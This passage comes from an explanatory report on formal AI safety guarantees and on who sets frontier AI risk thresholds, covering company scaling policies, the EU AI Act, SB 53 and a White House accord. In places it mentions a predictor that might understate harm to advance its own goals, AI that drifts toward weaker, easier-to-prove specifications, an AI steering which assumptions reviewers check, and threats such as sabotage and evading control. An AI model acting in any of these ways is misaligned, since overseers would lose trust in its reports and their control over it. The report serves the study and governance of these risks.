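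Ammann replies that even guarantees covering short periods can be useful. The verifier can prove that, for the next couple of steps, a simpler and more cautious controller could still take over and bring the system back to safety, without having to prove that the AI will stay safe indefinitely. RSS does this with braking. The method needs a controller that can always recover, so the problem of the half-moved database applies here too.

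Her point about the temperature is sound, but it assumes that somebody knows the temperature will stay below 50. An engineer can find such a limit for a machine by testing it and adding a margin. Physics limits how hard a driver can brake, and designing for that limit makes the car slow but still usable. For the readers of an email, the only limit that is certain to hold is too wide to be useful. The feasibility of a cautious world model therefore varies greatly between rows of the table, and a general defence of the method can't settle it.

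Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such a model is possible, they reason, people could use one for verification. But a proof of safety has to cover every course of events that the AI could set off, while an AI planning harm needs to predict only one.

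They also argue, as Ammann does, that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down. Testing, for example, assumes that the test situations resemble the real ones. This is a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that the written ones are true. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that proofs connect a program to its specification but provide no assurance about the gap between the specification and the world.

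### A proof about an honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, has since worked on a different kind of guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that only estimates the probability that statements are true. A separate program, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause a specified harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high. Training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm to advance goals of its own, but Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is small under stated assumptions.

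One assumption is that the training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so training doesn't favor answers that bring about one outcome over another. Another is that dangerous predictors are rare among all those that training could produce. This is plausible for harms that require many wrong answers to work together, since that is unlikely to happen by accident, but not for harms that a single wrong answer could cause, which the proof leaves out. The developers must also make sure that nobody has selected the training data to mislead the predictor, and they need software that separates facts in the data from people's claims. Bengio and colleagues have specified what that software must do but have not yet built it.

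The theorem takes the acceptable level of harm as a parameter that somebody else has to supply, and its unit is also a choice. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if it releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the first exceed the second by more than a set factor. With a factor of two, if the chance of harm is otherwise one in a million, the answer may raise it to about two in a million. If the chance is already 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the answer may raise it to 33% (odds of 2 to 4), an increase of 13 percentage points. The same factor therefore permits a much larger increase when the situation is already dangerous, which is where a government might well want the stricter rule.

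The guarantee also excludes misuse by people and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety against the best prediction that the available evidence supports, so a hazard that left no trace in the data would not count as a failure. This resembles the "reasonably foreseeable" standard for cars. But IEEE's working group at least listed the behaviours that a car developer must consider, whereas here the training data determines what is foreseeable.

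These limits are all in the paper's opening pages, which makes it a good model of how to publish a guarantee. A regulator could ask for evidence on each one. The rarity of dangerous predictors would probably be the hardest to check, because nobody can sample enough of them to measure how rare they are.

### When AI writes the assumptions

Writing specifications and world models by hand is slow, so supporters expect AI to do much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs people can read, and could propose and criticise specifications. ARIA's toolkit is designed for large numbers of AI agents doing this work.

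A small, well-tested program can check each step of a proof written by an AI, so nobody has to trust the AI, but no program can check in the same way whether a specification expresses what people wanted. Ammann writes in her plan for ARIA that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

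Suppose someone asks for a rule that a car must never hit the car in front. An AI might translate this as "whenever the car in front brakes, this car brakes within one second". This version is precise, and a verifier could prove that the software obeys it. But a car that follows at five metres and brakes gently would satisfy it and could still hit the car in front.

Errors of this kind are likely to favour weaker specifications, because these are easier to prove, and training or rewarding an AI for finished proofs can push it towards them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop for mathematics that partly guards against this by counting a formal statement as a good translation only if the AI can prove it and also use it to prove other things. A safety rule has no such second test, because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to help with further proofs.

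People can still examine what the rule permits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If one sets b_max at 8 metres per second squared and the other at 10, the AI could show the crash that results under the first rule when the car ahead brakes at 9, and the longer gaps and slower traffic that result under the second. Someone who couldn't read either formula could still have an opinion about those outcomes. The previous section's test, which involves breaking a program on purpose to see whether the proof fails, would catch the rule about braking within a second.

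World models that AI has learned from data raise a similar problem. As one check, Dalrymple and colleagues propose testing whether the learned model gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. This would expose a model that ignored a known hazard, but not one that missed a hazard nobody has written about. Simulating experts with language models would give AI a larger role, since it would supply the risk estimates people use to judge AI. If the simulated experts came from the same model as the agent under review, both could have the same blind spot.

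The number of assumptions also makes review difficult. Reviewing a world model with 10,000 AI-written assumptions at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. Ammann wants tools that direct people's attention to the decisions that matter most. If an AI picks those decisions by its own judgement, it also controls which assumptions nobody checks. It would be safer for the verifier to recalculate the guarantee with each number made somewhat worse, then send reviewers the numbers that change it most. In the RSS example, reviewers would see braking and response time first. This method would not find an assumption that the AI had left out.

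## Who sets the safety assumptions for advanced AI today

None of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, has a formal guarantee of overall safety. But people already decide which threats to test these models for, and how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. A proof about such a model would probably start from those decisions. Most of the people making them are employees of the companies that build the models. Governments in Europe and the United States have mostly told or asked the companies to write down their choices.

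### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists the dangers the company watches for and sets thresholds for them.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by an AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, faster AI research, AI that evades control |
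| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A large speed-up, either observed or expected | Lower level: the model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Higher level, for example: a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Who approves changes | The board | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |

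These thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, but the chance that somebody gets hurt also depends on things outside the model. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, the company's safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in fifty of the rest would succeed. That gives 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If 1,000 people try, there is one every five years, with the same model and safeguards. A capability threshold doesn't specify how many people will try, which is part of the threat model, or whether one attack in fifty years is acceptable.

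Outsiders have no vote on any of the three policies, and the companies can change them quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version made the biggest change. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this promise with more flexible responses. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, which makes its safety standard depend partly on the least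 careful company in the market.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long commentary on the February change, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and welcomes the regular risk reports that the new policy introduced. But GovAI also notes that these reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose, and worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

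### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

If AI models start to speed up AI research, a company may pass its other thresholds before it is ready. Anthropic's handling of this danger in 2026 is unusually well documented because an outside group reviewed the company's reasoning.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The report's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence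 was not public, including the survey and the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, but other readers have only the report's summary, so they can't check the company's judgement, just as they can't check the number of attackers assumed for a nuclear plant. METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so the company's reports are no longer the only account.

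A company also has to decide whether to wait until it observes a speed-up or act as soon as it expects one. Waiting adds a delay, which matters much as response time does. If the rate of progress doubles on 1 January and the company needs four months of results to be sure, its models will have made eight months of progress at the old rate by the end of April. A company that acts on its expectations can start preparing in January, but it will have some false alarms. Anthropic's threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, which is the more cautious design. Its weakness is that the expected speed-up is forecast by the same company that has to live with the forecast's consequences.

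Those consequences are milder than they would have been a year earlier, because Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training. METR can embarrass or persuade the company with its reviews, but it has no power to declare the threshold met.

### What Europe leaves to the companies

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than a thousand participants, including model developers, academics and civil-society groups. The developers also met with the drafters in separate workshops. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission by other means that they comply.

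The code names four risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A signatory can't leave out a risk it considers far-fetched, as it could in its own policy.

Under the code, each signatory defines what level of risk is acceptable. Signatories divide each risk into tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and decide which tier would be too dangerous. They must also leave a safety margin and explain how they chose it. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not carry on as before. But two companies could set different limits and both follow the code, much as two carmakers can assume different walking speeds under IEEE 2846.

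Signatories give the Commission their full safety framework and a report on each model, but publish only summaries, where these help to reduce the risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

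So the Commission can reject a company's threshold, although it did not choose one itself. This is a real check, similar to the one the FAA had over Boeing. Its effectiveness will depend on whether the Commission's staff know enough to dispute a company's tiers and whether they examine them before a model is on sale.

### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

A separate part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and technical standards are supposed to explain how. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave the job of writing these standards to their joint committee, JTC 21. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

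Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the committee's members in January 2025 and found that 55% of the 143 worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The group argued that large technology firms were in effect writing their own rules.

The committee's rules partly limit companies' influence. National standards bodies vote, not companies, so a firm gets no votes however many experts it sends. The count takes account of each country's population. EU law also requires the standards organisations to make room for small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, whose European associations can attend and comment but can't vote. The committee still needs experts who know how the software works. Standards work is slow and mostly unpaid, so the experts who take part tend to have employers willing to pay for their time.

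In practice, drafting matters at least as much as voting, because a national body usually votes on a text whose wording the experts have already settled. But a count of members can't show who shaped the wording, and the 55% majority is weaker than it looks if consultants and manufacturers disagree.

The committee was also late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed it to publish delayed standards straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote. Skipping that vote saves months but removes national bodies' last chance to refuse the final text. A member state or the European Parliament can still formally object to a standard afterwards.

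### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

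California's legislature defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an incident that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall below OpenAI's threshold. This is one of the few places where elected representatives have put a number on the harm that frontier developers must consider, though they did not set a maximum acceptable probability for that harm.

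SB 53 also makes a voluntary policy harder to ignore. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But a developer can change a threshold it finds inconvenient without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

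### Auditors before standards

At the federal level, AI companies' commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The government had been discussing voluntary standards for releasing new models since at least July, according to Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

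Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

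The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

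The White House did not say who drafts the minimum standards. The wording suggests that the companies do, since the standards are internal and the signatories promised to have them in place. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a government working group on the accord. They may influence the standards, but no public document gives the working group a vote on them, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

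A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards to audit against, so the two may agree on the scope of the work before anyone has written down what good controls look like. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force has also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force's 120 days run until about 12 February 2027, nearly two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

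Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that examines controls it helped to design. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. She would gain from stricter requirements, because accredited firms like hers could meet them, but her examples are still good. Two companies could satisfy the accord today with very different audits.

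An audit of this kind also doesn't test the company's assumptions, because the auditor checks only whether controls work as the company intends. If a company monitors only for attacks by lone amateurs, an auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works, just as guards can pass every mock attack that stays within the design basis threat. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR went further and assessed whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about risk. The accord does not require or rule out such a review.

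### Who decides and who can object

| Body | Who decides | Who can object | What the public sees | What leads to a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Company leaders or the board | Staff, reviewers and critics, without a veto | The policy and edited risk reports | The company's own judgement, plus a yearly review under SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts drafted it, and each signatory sets its own risk tiers | Participants commented on drafts; the Commission can challenge a company | The code, and summaries of companies' frameworks | A review of the code at least every two years |
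| JTC 21 | National standards bodies | National bodies during the enquiry; member states and the European Parliament later | Drafts during the enquiry; finished standards are usually for sale | Periodic review or a new request from the Commission |
| SB 53 | The legislature defined catastrophe, and each developer sets its thresholds | The attorney general, if a developer breaks its framework | Frameworks, with redactions | New legislation; a state agency recommends updates yearly from 2027 |
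| White House accord | Apparently the six companies | Auditors, board committees and the task force, without legal powers under the accord | The accord and its deadlines | The companies' regular meetings |

Several bodies can punish a company for breaking its own rule, but only the Commission has clear power to act against a company whose rule is too weak. None of the five has set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. ARIA's research on public deliberation might eventually suggest how to choose a limit, but no government has arranged to use the result.

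### Should developers keep the choice?

Developers know the most about their models, and the models change fast. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months, while the UN group that amended the lane-keeping regulation went more than three years without meeting. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law could find them useless within a year. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Anthropic (2026) wants its approach to be "exportable", meaning that others can copy it. Company policies did come first, and SB 53 and the EU code both adopted their basic design of thresholds linked to safeguards.

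Developers may also be more candid about rules they chose themselves, because a company that expects a fine for crossing a threshold has a reason not to check carefully whether it has.

On the other side, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wants legal liability and regulation. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause is evidence for his claim about competition, since the company said openly that its competitors' behaviour affected what it could commit to. A rule that bound every developer would remove that excuse. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But each company would also gain from a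 lenient standard.

The argument from expertise is stronger for some choices than for others. Only a developer can say how a model performs on a new test, or how quickly the company could shut it down, but developers have no special knowledge of how many deaths would be acceptable, or how small the chance of them should be. California's legislators defined a catastrophe without knowing how to train a model. The argument from speed also has a limit, because a company that can tighten a threshold in a month can loosen it just as fast. Requiring outside approval only for loosening would keep most of the flexibility. The accord's signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".
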